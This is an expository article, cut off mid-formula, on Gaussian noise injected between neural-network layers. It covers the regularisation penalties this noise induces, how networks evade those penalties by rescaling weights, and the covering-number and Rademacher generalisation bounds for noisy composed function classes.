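# Gaussian Noise Between the Layers of a Neural Network: Regularisation and Generalisation Bounds

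## Noisy networks, expected outputs and measures of capacity

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a score for each label the image might have. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each sum. A neuron is one such sum together with its activation function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The goal is a low error on examples outside that set, and learning theory tries to bound this error in advance.

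Gaussian noise injection adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve, to the output of each neuron. Engineers use it mainly as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data. Theorists use it to prove error bounds that are hard, and sometimes impossible, to prove for the same network without noise. They can do this because noise between layers blurs the fine detail that one layer can pass to the next. In some of these bounds the standard deviation of the noise, σ, appears only inside a logarithm, so almost any amount of noise is enough, but others contain 1/σ² and become too large to be useful when σ is small.

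### Where the noise enters

Write h₀(x) = x for the input, W_k for the weights of layer k and φ for the activation function. A network without noise computes h_k = φ(W_k h_{k−1}), layer after layer, up to the output. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, write the noisy version as two steps per layer:

ĥ_k = φ(W_k h̃_{k−1}), then h̃_k = ĥ_k + ε_k, with ε_k ~ N(0, σ_k² I).

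Each layer takes the noisy output of the previous layer as input, then adds independent Gaussian noise to each neuron's output. Noise from an early layer therefore passes through all the later ones, and it does not stay Gaussian because the activation functions are nonlinear. In a sigmoid network, the activation φ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) keeps every output between 0 and 1 before noise is added, so a noise scale of 0.1 is a tenth of a neuron's range.

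Authors differ on whether to add noise at the input and output of the network. Camuto and colleagues add noise to the input and the hidden layers but not to the output. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, add it after every layer, including the last. They add noise to the final output for the sake of the proof, and because this noise has mean zero, averaging the output removes it.

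### Three uses of noise, and three different functions

The most common practice is to add noise during training and switch it off for prediction, as the *GaussianNoise layer* in the Keras software library does. The network that makes the predictions is then noise-free, so a generalisation bound whose proof requires noise gives no guarantee for it. The noise may well have led training to a better network, through its effect on the training loss.

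The two cases are easy to confuse. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduces noise on neuron outputs as a form of regularisation during training, but its bound applies to a network in which noise perturbs the features at every layer. Camuto and colleagues also average over the noise, but they average the loss, which leaves them with a penalty on the noise-free network.

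If the noise instead stays on at prediction and the network runs once per prediction, the same input can get different answers. Learning theory has long studied such predictors, called Gibbs or randomised classifiers. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) defines them as classifiers that draw a function at random for each input and predict with it. The quantity to bound is the average error of single draws, E[loss(f(x), y)], where f(x) is the random output, y the correct label and E the average over the noise. PAC-Bayes bounds, which are designed for randomised predictors, control this quantity.

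The remaining possibility is to average the noise out of the prediction itself. This gives the expected-output network

h(x) = E[f(x)],

an ordinary deterministic function again, though in general a different one from the noise-free network. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani prove their 2022 bounds for classes of such functions. In a later paper on recurrent networks, which apply the same layers at every step of a sequence, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023), in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity*, call the construction "derandomization by expectation". They remark there that a similar result holds for the random functions directly, and that they average mainly to allow a clean comparison with noise-free networks. The quantity to bound is loss(E[f(x)], y), with the average inside the loss. In practice one has to approximate the average by running the network many times, which costs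 computation.

For a convex loss, such as squared error, the loss of the average prediction is at most the average loss of the individual draws, by Jensen's inequality. Classification error is not convex, and there the two can differ greatly. The best-known comparison concerns the majority vote, which outputs the label that most draws favour. The vote is wrong only when at least half of the draws are wrong, so its error is at most twice the expected error of a single draw, a bound restated in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015). This bound can be very loose. If 49% of the draws are wrong on every input, the vote is always right, but the bound on its error is 98%.

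The expected output is not a majority vote either, at least when outputs are real-valued scores. Suppose the score on some input is −0.04 in nine draws out of ten and +0.4 in the tenth, and that a negative score is correct. Single draws err 10% of the time and the vote is right, but the average score is +0.004, so the expected-output network is wrong. Its error can therefore be more than twice the average error of single draws, which is impossible for the majority vote. A bound for one of these predictors does not apply to another without further argument, and such arguments are still appearing. According to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026), most PAC-Bayes analyses do not directly control the vote's own gap between training and test error. For a single deterministic classifier, *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) has to combine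 three PAC-Bayes bounds.

### A smoothed threshold

One neuron is enough to see what averaging does. Take a hard threshold, which outputs 1 if its input is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and feed it a + σz, where a is a fixed number and z is standard normal noise. The output is 1 exactly when z ≥ −a/σ. Its expected value is the probability of that event,

E[output] = Φ(a/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The jump has become a ramp. Its slope is steepest at a = 0, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. That is 4 when σ = 0.1 and 40 when σ = 0.01.

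At a = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, the three uses of noise give different outputs. With the noise switched off, the threshold outputs 1. With the noise on, a single draw is 1 with probability 0.69 and 0 otherwise, while the expected output is fixed at 0.69. With σ = 0.01 the differences nearly disappear, since Φ(5) is 0.9999997, and the noise affects only inputs within a few hundredths of the threshold.

The smoothing depends on the noise coming before the threshold. The average has to be of the whole network's output, after the later layers have acted on the noise. Averaging each layer's noisy output separately would just give the noise-free output, because the noise has mean zero.

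### From training error to error on new data

Whichever function makes the predictions, its error on new data splits into two parts. Wu (2025), in *Statistical Foundation of Learning*, writes the split for a function h as

R(h) = R̂(h) + [R(h) − R̂(h)].

R̂(h) is the average loss on the m training examples, which is computable, and R(h) is the average loss over the distribution the examples come from. The term in brackets is the generalisation gap.

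The gap between training loss and expected loss is easy to bound for a function chosen before seeing any data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a gap larger than t by 2e^(−2mt²), where m is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most about 0.016 with 99% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to a trained network, because training selected it from many functions for doing well on this particular sample, and some of that success may be luck.

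The usual remedy is a bound that holds at once for every member of the hypothesis class, which is the set of all functions the learner might have returned, for example all networks of one architecture. If the class has N members, the chance that at least one of them has a large gap is at most N times the chance for one. The bound on the gap then becomes √(ln(2N/δ)/(2m)), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a million functions and the same 10,000 examples, it is 0.031. This is slightly less than twice the bound for one function, because the bound depends on N only through a logarithm.

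A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so counting members will not do. What one can count is the different behaviours that the class shows on a sample. For functions with yes-or-no outputs the classical measure is the VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook, work through small cases:

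- Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. With two points, no threshold that says 1 to its left can label the left point 0 and the right point 1.
- Intervals have dimension 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points and misses the middle one.
- Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have dimension 4. Given five points, any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest contains the fifth as well.

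In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but this is not always true. The textbook also gives a class of rounded sine waves that has only one parameter, the frequency, but infinite VC dimension.

The VC dimension matters because it limits how many ways a class can label a sample. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of m points once m exceeds d + 1, where e is about 2.718. For rectangles and a thousand points, this bound is about 2 × 10¹¹, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. The logarithm of the bound is about d ln(m/d), so the infinite class behaves like a finite one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is both necessary and sufficient to come within ε of the best function in the class. This required sample size is called the sample complexity of the class.

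Expected-output networks return real numbers, so two of them almost never agree exactly, and their capacity can't be measured by counting labellings. Covering numbers measure it instead. For m fixed inputs, the distance between two functions is the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. An ε-cover is a finite set of functions from the class such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them, and the covering number is the size of the smallest ε-cover. The uniform covering number, N(ε, m), is the largest covering number over all choices of m inputs.

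For example, the smoothed threshold functions Φ((x − t)/σ), with t anywhere between 0 and 1, have slope at most 0.4/σ, so moving t by 2.5εσ changes no output by more than ε. Positions 5εσ apart therefore suffice for a cover, which needs about 0.2/(εσ) functions, whatever the number of inputs. As σ shrinks, the maximum slope grows like 1/σ, but the logarithm of the covering number grows only like ln(1/σ). At ε = 0.1, cutting σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the number of functions in the cover from 200 to 20,000, and its logarithm from 5.3 to 9.9.

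### Ramp loss, and the bound in numbers

A cover of the functions is useful only if functions with nearly equal outputs also have nearly equal losses. Classification error lacks this property, because a small change in the scores can make a correct prediction wrong. The ramp loss avoids this problem by changing gradually with the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. The loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least a chosen threshold γ, and falls linearly in between. With γ = 0.1, for example, a margin of 0.03 gives a loss of 0.7. The ramp loss is never smaller than the classification error, so an upper bound on the ramp loss also bounds the classification error. It changes by at most 2/γ times the change in the outputs, so Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani can turn any γε/2-cover of the functions into an ε-cover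 of their losses. For the expected-output network, the margin is computed from the averaged scores.

Rademacher complexity connects covers to the gap. Give each training example z_i a random sign s_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best member of the class can line up its losses with these meaningless signs:

Rad = (1/m) E[ sup over f of Σ s_i f(z_i) ].

A class that can follow pure chance in this way can also fit the accidents of a real sample. The standard theorem says that with probability 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

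true ramp loss ≤ training ramp loss + 2 Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

For a finite set of N functions with losses between 0 and 1, a lemma of Massart gives Rad ≤ √(2 ln N/m). For an infinite class, using an ε-cover adds at most ε to the bound, so Rad ≤ ε + √(2 ln N(ε, m)/m), where N(ε, m) is here the covering number of the losses. The key quantity is the logarithm of the covering number divided by the sample size.

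Dudley's entropy integral refines this by using covers at every scale instead of one:

Rad ≤ inf over ε of { 4ε + (12/√m) ∫ √(ln N(ν, m)) dν }, with ν running from ε to 1/2.

*When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes the integral as combining contributions from different scales, where coarse covers capture the global structure of the class and fine covers capture its local complexity.

The single-scale version is enough for the smoothed thresholds. We subtract 1/2 from the output so that its sign gives the label, and take γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence. With only two labels and one score, the loss changes by at most 1/γ times the change in output, so the cover of the functions needs radius 0.001. At σ = 0.01, the cover has about 20,000 members and the bound on the gap is 0.16. Reducing σ ten-thousandfold, to 0.000001, raises the bound only to 0.19.

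However, hard thresholds without noise do slightly better. They produce at most 10,001 labellings of 10,000 points, and the same calculation, with no cover radius to add, gives 0.13. A single threshold has so little capacity that noise does not help, so any benefit must come from feeding one layer into another.

The constants deserve a warning too. In the version that Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani use for recurrent networks, a learner that minimises training loss comes within

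16ε + 24√(ln N(γε, m)/m) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

of the best ramp loss in the class. The middle term alone stays below 1 only if m exceeds 576 times the logarithm of the covering number. For a class whose logarithm is a million, which is modest for a modern network, that means more than half a billion examples.

### Distances between random outputs

A noisy network gives a distribution of outputs for each input, so covering a class of noisy networks requires a distance between distributions. Two distances recur in this subject. The total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distributions have densities, it is half the area between their density curves. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

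The TV distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other, regardless of how far it moves. Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far it moves. For example, if one distribution always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 0.001, the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.001. The TV distance is 1, its maximum, because an output of exactly 0 is certain under the first distribution and impossible under the second.

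Gaussian noise removes this disagreement. It spreads each spike into a bell curve of width σ, and if σ is large compared with 0.001 the two curves overlap almost entirely. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani use the bound

TV(N(a, σ²), N(b, σ²)) ≤ |a − b|/(2σ),

which holds in any number of dimensions with |a − b| as the ordinary distance between the centres. For the two spikes and σ = 0.01 it gives 0.05. The exact value is 0.04, or 0.4 × 0.001/σ, and the factor 0.4/σ is the steepest slope of the smoothed threshold. This is no coincidence. The threshold's expected output is the probability of an event, and TV distance is the most that the probability of any event can change. So no function with values between 0 and 1, however jagged, can have an expected output steeper than 0.4/σ once Gaussian noise enters just before it. The hard threshold is already the worst case.

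A bound on TV distance also bounds the difference between expected outputs. If two random outputs lie between −B and B and their TV distance is at most ε, their averages differ by at most 2Bε. With p output neurons, the distance between the average outputs is at most 2Bε√p. A TV cover is a finite set of random functions that contains, for each noisy network in the class, a function within TV distance ε of it on every input. Averaging the outputs of these functions therefore gives an ordinary cover of the expected-output networks, with no more members and with radius 2Bε√p. This means one can work with the full distributions and average only at the end.

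## How injected noise changes the training loss

Each training step lowers the loss for one random draw of the injected noise, so over many steps training favours weights with a low average loss across draws. When the noise is small, this average is close to the loss without noise plus a penalty.

To derive the penalty, write h for the vector of values that receive noise, ε for the noise and L(h) for the loss as a function of those values. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

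L(h + ε) ≈ L(h) + ε·∇L(h) + ½ εᵀHε,

where ∇L holds the first derivatives of the loss and the matrix H, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives. Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, the products of noise on two different neurons average to zero because the two are independent, and the square of each neuron's noise averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H survives:

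E[L(h + ε)] ≈ L(h) + (σ²/2) tr H,

where the trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Where the loss curves upwards, a step in one direction costs more than the opposite step saves, so noise raises the average.

The same calculation works for any quantity inside a network, including the weights, which is the case relevant to PAC-Bayes bounds. *PRISM* (2026) applies it to noise on a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text. The calculation does require noise with mean zero. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) studies impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. This noise can only make a white pixel darker, so its mean is not zero and the first-order term does not vanish. The term is largest for pixels that are already black or white, and zero for mid-grey ones.

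### Noise on the input

The oldest version of the result concerns noise on the training inputs. Experiments had already shown that such noise can improve a network's performance on new data when Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what it does to the loss. For one input x, one output y(x), a target t and the squared error ½(y − t)², the expansion gives

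½(y − t)² + (σ²/2)[(y′)² + (y − t)y″],

where y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the input. (The printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the last term, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

The first term in the square brackets penalises steep functions. The second can be negative without limit, so a training algorithm that minimised it directly could diverge. Bishop showed that this term drops out at order σ². With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the function that minimises the squared error without noise is the average target at each x. Small noise moves this minimiser by an amount of order σ². At the new minimum, y − t therefore has an average of order σ² at each x, even if individual targets lie far from y, and the second term contributes only at order σ⁴.

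The remaining penalty, (σ²/2)(y′)², is a Tikhonov regulariser, which adds squared derivatives of a function to the loss to favour smooth functions. One can therefore minimise the penalised loss directly, without injecting noise.

The argument assumes many targets near each input, but a modern network is usually trained with one label per image. The term containing y − t may still be small if the network fits its training targets almost exactly, because y − t is then close to zero at every training point. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) restates the equivalence for deep networks and extends the method to noise adapted to the geometry of the data. It assumes that real inputs lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it.

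### Noise at every layer

Camuto and colleagues carried the calculation through a whole network with noise on the input and every hidden layer. Let J_k, the Jacobian of layer k, be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the values in that layer, and let H_L be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. Averaging out the noise adds the term

R = ½ Σ_k σ_k² tr(J_kᵀ H_L J_k),

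averaged over the training examples, plus a remainder. For the squared loss ½‖y − f‖², H_L is the identity matrix, and R becomes ½ Σ_k σ_k²‖J_k‖², where ‖J_k‖² is the sum of the squared entries. To first order, σ_k²‖J_k‖² is the variance that the noise in layer k causes in the outputs. The penalty is thus half the total output variance.

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For this loss, H_L depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the correct label. Each diagonal entry is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one label. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The penalty therefore comes mostly from inputs for which the network's prediction is uncertain.

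The remainder may not be small compared with R. By the chain rule, the trace of the full Hessian has a second part, which multiplies the slope of the loss by the curvature of the network. The same awkward term appears in the 1995 analysis. Like R, it is of order σ², so making the noise smaller doesn't make it negligible beside R. Camuto and colleagues put it in the remainder and rely partly on measurement to justify this. In six-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer, they compared R with the remainder for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on a set of Boston house prices. R was larger for all 250 random initialisations. In ten networks it also stayed larger over the first 100 training steps, which cover only the start of training.

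A better test is to train with R and no noise. At a variance of 0.1 (a noise scale of about 0.32), convolutional and fully connected networks trained this way on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, had nearly the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with noise. Networks trained with neither R nor noise had clearly different test loss. So R seems to capture most of the noise's effect in these small networks.

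The approximation can also fail completely, because it depends only on the function's behaviour very close to the noise-free values, while the noise can shift them by σ or so. The hard threshold of the previous section has zero derivatives everywhere except at its jump, so the expansion predicts no penalty for an input of 0.05. With σ = 0.1, however, the threshold outputs 0 instead of 1 in 31% of draws. If the target is 1, this raises the average of ½(y − t)² from 0 to 0.15.

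Some later methods use penalties of this kind directly. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and *Explicit Dropout* (2026) replaces this random switching with a deterministic penalty in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *DREG* (2026) penalises the Jacobian of each layer and had the highest average accuracy of the regularisers compared on its benchmarks, 76.7%. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, lost the least accuracy under noise, 2.35% against 3.84% with no regulariser. These results support controlling sensitivity layer by layer, though not necessarily with noise.

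### High frequencies and late layers

Penalising derivatives also penalises high frequencies. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so the mean squared derivative of a wave grows with the square of its frequency. At equal amplitude, a wave of frequency 50 is penalised a hundred times as much as one of frequency 5. Camuto and colleagues prove a general version of this. They use the Fourier transform to split the function computed from each layer onwards into waves, and show that R weights the high frequencies more heavily.

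They tested this on sums of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. Six-layer networks trained with noise of variance 0.1 overfitted less than networks trained without it, and learned functions with less high-frequency content. But the target itself contained those high frequencies, and a preference for smooth functions helps only when the fine detail in the training data is mostly random.

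The penalty does not fall evenly on the layers. Take a chain of three single-neuron linear layers, with output w₃w₂w₁x and noise of equal variance on the input and both hidden values. For the loss ½(y − f)², the penalty is

(σ²/2)(w₃²w₂²w₁² + w₃²w₂² + w₃²).

The last weight appears in three terms, the middle one in two and the first in one, because noise from every earlier point passes through the last layer. In general, the derivative of layer k appears in k of the Jacobians. Camuto and colleagues found a matching pattern in trained networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The active weights got smaller from each layer to the next in networks trained with noise, but networks trained without it showed no such order.

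### Margins and calibration

Smaller derivatives should make a classifier harder to disturb. Here the margin of an input means the distance one must move it before the predicted label changes, unlike the margin between scores in the ramp loss. To first order, this distance is at least

(s_A − s_B)/(√2 ‖J₀‖),

where s_A is the score of the correct label, s_B the next highest score and J₀ the Jacobian with respect to the input. A score gap of 2 and a Jacobian norm of 4 give a margin of at least 0.35, and halving the norm doubles this to 0.71. But the gap has to stay the same. If training merely halves all the scores, it halves the numerator as well and gains nothing, so a smaller Jacobian alone is weak evidence of a larger margin.

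Camuto and colleagues also tested robustness directly. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with no noise, noise on the input only, or noise of variance 0.1 on all layers. They then added Gaussian noise of increasing variance to the test images. Accuracy fell most slowly for the networks trained with noise on all layers and for those trained with R. The Jacobian norms were also smallest with noise on all layers. This is evidence of robustness to random noise, which is a weaker property than robustness to changes chosen by an attacker.

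A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins. If a network gives 90% confidence to 1,000 images and gets 800 right, that bin contributes a difference of ten percentage points. Training with noise lowered this error on both image sets, for fully connected and convolutional networks. Training with R gave part of this improvement. The noise-trained networks made fewer predictions with near-total confidence. Good calibration doesn't imply high accuracy, since random guesses with suitably low confidence are almost perfectly calibrated on a set with equally many images of each class.

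### The randomness that averaging removes

R describes the average effect of the noise, but each training step uses only one draw. The difference between that draw's effect and the average adds randomness to the gradient, which sets the direction of the weight update. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied this difference in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* and found that it does harm.

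Injecting Gaussian noise produces non-Gaussian noise on the gradient. The gradient for a weight is the product of the value the weight multiplies and the sensitivity of the loss to the neuron the weight feeds. Both factors are noisy, and a product of two roughly Gaussian quantities has heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning it takes extreme values more often. Nonlinear activations also make the distribution asymmetric. In experiments with linear activations, the heavy tails remained but the asymmetry disappeared.

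They trained four-layer networks on the sine-wave task, using the whole training set at every step so that the injected noise was the only source of randomness. Averaging the loss over 16 draws of the noise per step gave a lower training loss than using one draw. They then added random noise to the 16-draw gradients. Heavy-tailed, asymmetric noise fitted to the one-draw gradients reproduced the one-draw training curve. Fitted Gaussian noise did not, and the networks did better with it. This is good evidence that the shape of the gradient noise matters as well as its size.

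The theory behind the result is less conclusive. It models the gradient noise with stable distributions, whose heavy-tailed members have infinite variance, although the paper's own theorem for additive noise implies that all moments of the gradient noise are finite. It then bounds how far from the minima of the loss training can settle. The bound grows as the tails get heavier and more asymmetric, but an upper bound doesn't show that the actual displacement is large. The evidence for a large displacement comes from simulations on the curve w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has minima at −1 and +1. Under strongly heavy-tailed and asymmetric noise, the process spent the most time at points far from both minima.

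Convolutional networks trained with R consistently did better on CIFAR-10 and SVHN test data than networks trained with noise of variance 0.1. The 2020 paper had described the two kinds of training as nearly identical, so the harm is probably modest compared with the regularising effect. The harm grows with the noise, and a practitioner can reduce it by averaging several draws at each step, which takes more computation.

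### Escape by rescaling

The penalty has a loophole, which two weights are enough to show. Let the network multiply its input by w₁, add noise and multiply by w₂:

f = w₂(w₁x + σz),

with z standard normal. With the squared loss (y − f)², the average over the noise is exactly

(y − w₂w₁x)² + σ²w₂².

The expansion has no remainder because the loss is quadratic in the noise. The noise-free function depends only on the product w₂w₁, but the penalty depends only on w₂. Dividing w₂ by ten and multiplying w₁ by ten therefore leaves the function unchanged but reduces the penalty to a hundredth of its value. With σ = 0.1 and both weights initially equal to 1, the penalty falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and larger rescalings can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. This happens because the signal between the layers grows while the noise stays the same size. The same rescaling works with ReLU layers, since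 multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by that number.

If x also receives noise of variance σ₀², the average loss gains the term σ₀²w₁²w₂². This term penalises the function itself, so, unlike the hidden-layer term, it cannot be reduced by rescaling the weights without changing the function.

In a network whose last layer is linear, the penalty for noise just before that layer is σ² times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, derived this for autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input, and concluded that additive Gaussian noise there acts as weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. When they used the autoencoder to initialise a classifier of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise on the hidden units gave 159 test errors, compared with 145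 for noise on the input alone. But in a classifier with two hidden layers trained from the start with labels, Gaussian noise cut the errors from 154 to 85, while dropout cut them to 110.

Ordinary weight decay also charges for the incoming weights, and this blocks the escape. Add λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the average loss above and hold the product w₁w₂ = P fixed. The cheapest way to split P between the two weights then costs

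2|P| √(λ(λ + σ²)).

With λ = 0.001, noise of scale 0.1 raises this penalty from 0.002|P| to 0.0066|P|. The noise now penalises the function, which it could not do alone. Bounded activations have a similar effect. If the hidden value cannot exceed 1 in size, an output of 3 requires w₂ to be at least 3, so the noise penalty is at least 9σ². Capacity bounds for noisy networks need bounded activations for a related reason.

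Real networks do escape the noise by growing their weights. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) added noise to one layer at a time in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They compared unrestricted weights with weights restricted to between −1 and 1. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to roughly mean zero and variance one, the unrestricted weights grew to 13 to 51 times the average size of the restricted ones, depending on the layer. Without batch normalisation, the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.7.

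The position of the noise explains the difference. When noise enters after a layer's weights but before normalisation, the network can offset it by increasing those weights. This raises the signal relative to the noise, and normalisation then restores the usual scale, so later layers need no adjustment. When noise enters after normalisation, the signal has a fixed size, so larger weights can't offset the noise in this way. Borras and colleagues accordingly found that noise tolerance levelled off at the layers without weights of their own. Offsetting the noise is useful for their purpose, which was running networks on noisy analogue hardware, but it weakens the noise's regularising effect.

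*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) penalises large weights and adds noise of scale 0.1 so that its networks cannot avoid the penalty by shrinking a signal in one layer and amplifying it later. According to the paper, this works only if nothing can amplify the signal without penalty before the noise is added. The paper therefore uses a form of normalisation that does not amplify weak signals, and applies weight decay to the layers that the penalty does not cover.

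Another remedy is to let the noise grow with the signal. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) compares additive noise with noise whose variance is proportional to a neuron's output or to its square. In the two-weight network, noise with variance proportional to the squared output gives the penalty σ²w₂²w₁²x², which rescaling cannot reduce. In the paper's experiments on a task made of four independent functions, each of a different input, networks trained with either kind of signal-dependent noise separated into four modules, while those trained with additive noise mixed the four computations.

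### Why a low penalty bounds no test error

The analysis so far describes which weights training tends to select, but it does not bound the generalisation gap. For example, suppose a function is constant near each training input, where it equals that input's label, and changes only between inputs. Its derivatives at the training inputs are zero, so the penalty for input noise is also zero, even if the labels came from coin tosses. The exact average loss is only slightly higher, provided that σ is much smaller than the distance between inputs. This function fits the training data perfectly but predicts new coin tosses no better than chance.

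Camuto and colleagues link the penalty to wide minima, regions where the loss changes little as the weights change and where networks often generalise well. They call this link contentious.

A penalty is hard to turn into a generalisation bound because it removes no functions from the hypothesis class, so the covering numbers stay the same. For a deep network, a bound needs either a hard limit on the functions that training may return or noise that stays in the predictor. Stronger results are possible for simpler models. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) studies a model that trains only the last layer on top of fixed random features, and shows that averaging over many noisy copies of the data amounts to adding a quadratic penalty on the trained weights and modifying the activation function. This equivalence relies on a separate theorem about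 how the model behaves as the numbers of examples, inputs and features grow together.

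## Adding noise between two function classes

Noise that stays in the predictor can reduce the covering number of the class, which a training penalty cannot do. The argument treats a network as a composition of simpler functions. An inner class F contains the functions that the early layers can compute, and an outer class H contains those that the later layers can compute. The composition H∘F contains every function h(f(x)) with f from F and h from H. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani show that the capacities of F and H do not always limit the capacity of H∘F, but that they do when a little Gaussian noise is added between f and h. With this noise, one can bound the capacity of a deep network by studying one layer at a time.

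### Small classes with an unbounded composition

The simplest example in the 2022 paper, Proposition 8, has one parameter. F contains the functions f(x) = wx, with w and x between 0 and 1, and H contains a single function, h(y) = 1/y. Both classes have small covers. Changing w by 0.1 changes wx by at most 0.1, so the slopes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give a 0.1-cover of F. H has only one member, so its covering number is 1.

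The composition contains the functions 1/(wx), and no finite set covers it at any radius ε. Suppose one did, and let w* be the smallest slope in that set. Choose a new slope w so small that 1/w > 1/w* + ε. Every slope ŵ in the set is at least w*, so at every input

1/(wx) − 1/(ŵx) = (1/x)(1/w − 1/ŵ) > ε/x > ε.

The new function is more than ε away from every member of the set, so the set was not a cover. (The printed proof chooses w using the smallest input, which guarantees a difference of ε only at that input. The choice above works at all of them.)

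A cover of F does not capture small differences, and h can amplify them. At x = 0.5, the slopes 0.001 and 0.002 give inner outputs of 0.0005 and 0.001, which almost any cover would treat as equal, but their reciprocals are 2,000 and 1,000.

Bounding the outputs, which rules out functions like 1/y, does not solve the problem, and neither does covering F and H more finely than one wants to cover the composition. Fathollah Pour (2022) gives an example in Proposition 9 of *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes of Functions*, a master's thesis that explains the same results more fully. Let F contain every function that moves each input by at most 0.01, and let H contain the hard thresholds. The identity function alone covers F at radius 0.01, and thresholds can label m points in only m + 1 ways. Place m points between 0 and 0.01 and set the threshold at 0.005. For any subset of the points,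 some function in F moves that subset up by 0.01 and the rest down by 0.01, which puts the two groups on opposite sides of the threshold. The composition therefore produces all 2^m labellings, which for 20 points is 1,048,576 instead of 21. The logarithm of the covering number is m ln 2, which grows as fast as the sample, so the bound on the generalisation gap never shrinks.

This F is small only at a radius of 0.01 or more. At finer radii its covering number grows exponentially with m. But the same failure can occur when F is small at every radius. An example is the earlier one-parameter class f(x) = wx, followed by the fixed function h(y) that is 1 where sin(1/y) ≥ 0 and 0 elsewhere. Written in terms of u = 1/x, the composition outputs 1 where sin(u/w) ≥ 0. These are the rounded sine waves of the first section, with frequency 1/w, and their VC dimension is infinite.

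### Why finite-valued outputs are safe

The problem disappears if the inner functions take only finitely many values. Call two such values 0 apart if they are equal and 1 apart otherwise. A cover of radius 0.5 then has to match the inner function exactly on every input, so h has no error to amplify. Proposition 7 gives the resulting bound,

N(ε, H∘F, m) ≤ N₁ · N(ε, H, mN₁),

where N₁ is the covering number of F on m inputs at radius 0.5. The second factor uses mN₁ inputs because one cover of H has to serve all N₁ inner functions on all m inputs.

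Hard thresholds, for example, can label 10,000 points in 10,001 ways. Suppose each outer function maps the two possible labels to numbers between 0 and 1. Each outer function is then a pair of numbers, and 100 pairs cover all the outer functions at radius 0.05. The composition therefore has a cover of about a million functions, and the logarithm of that number is only 13.8.

Neurons with real-valued outputs do not have this protection, so the theory needs another way to stop h from amplifying small errors.

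### The usual remedy: Lipschitz functions

The standard approach restricts the outer class. A function h is Lipschitz with constant L if |h(y) − h(y′)| ≤ L|y − y′| for every pair of inputs, so it stretches no distance by more than a factor of L. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) states the composition rule. Take a cover of F with radius ε_F. For each function in it, take a cover of H with radius ε_H on that function's outputs. The combined functions cover H∘F with radius

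Lε_F + ε_H.

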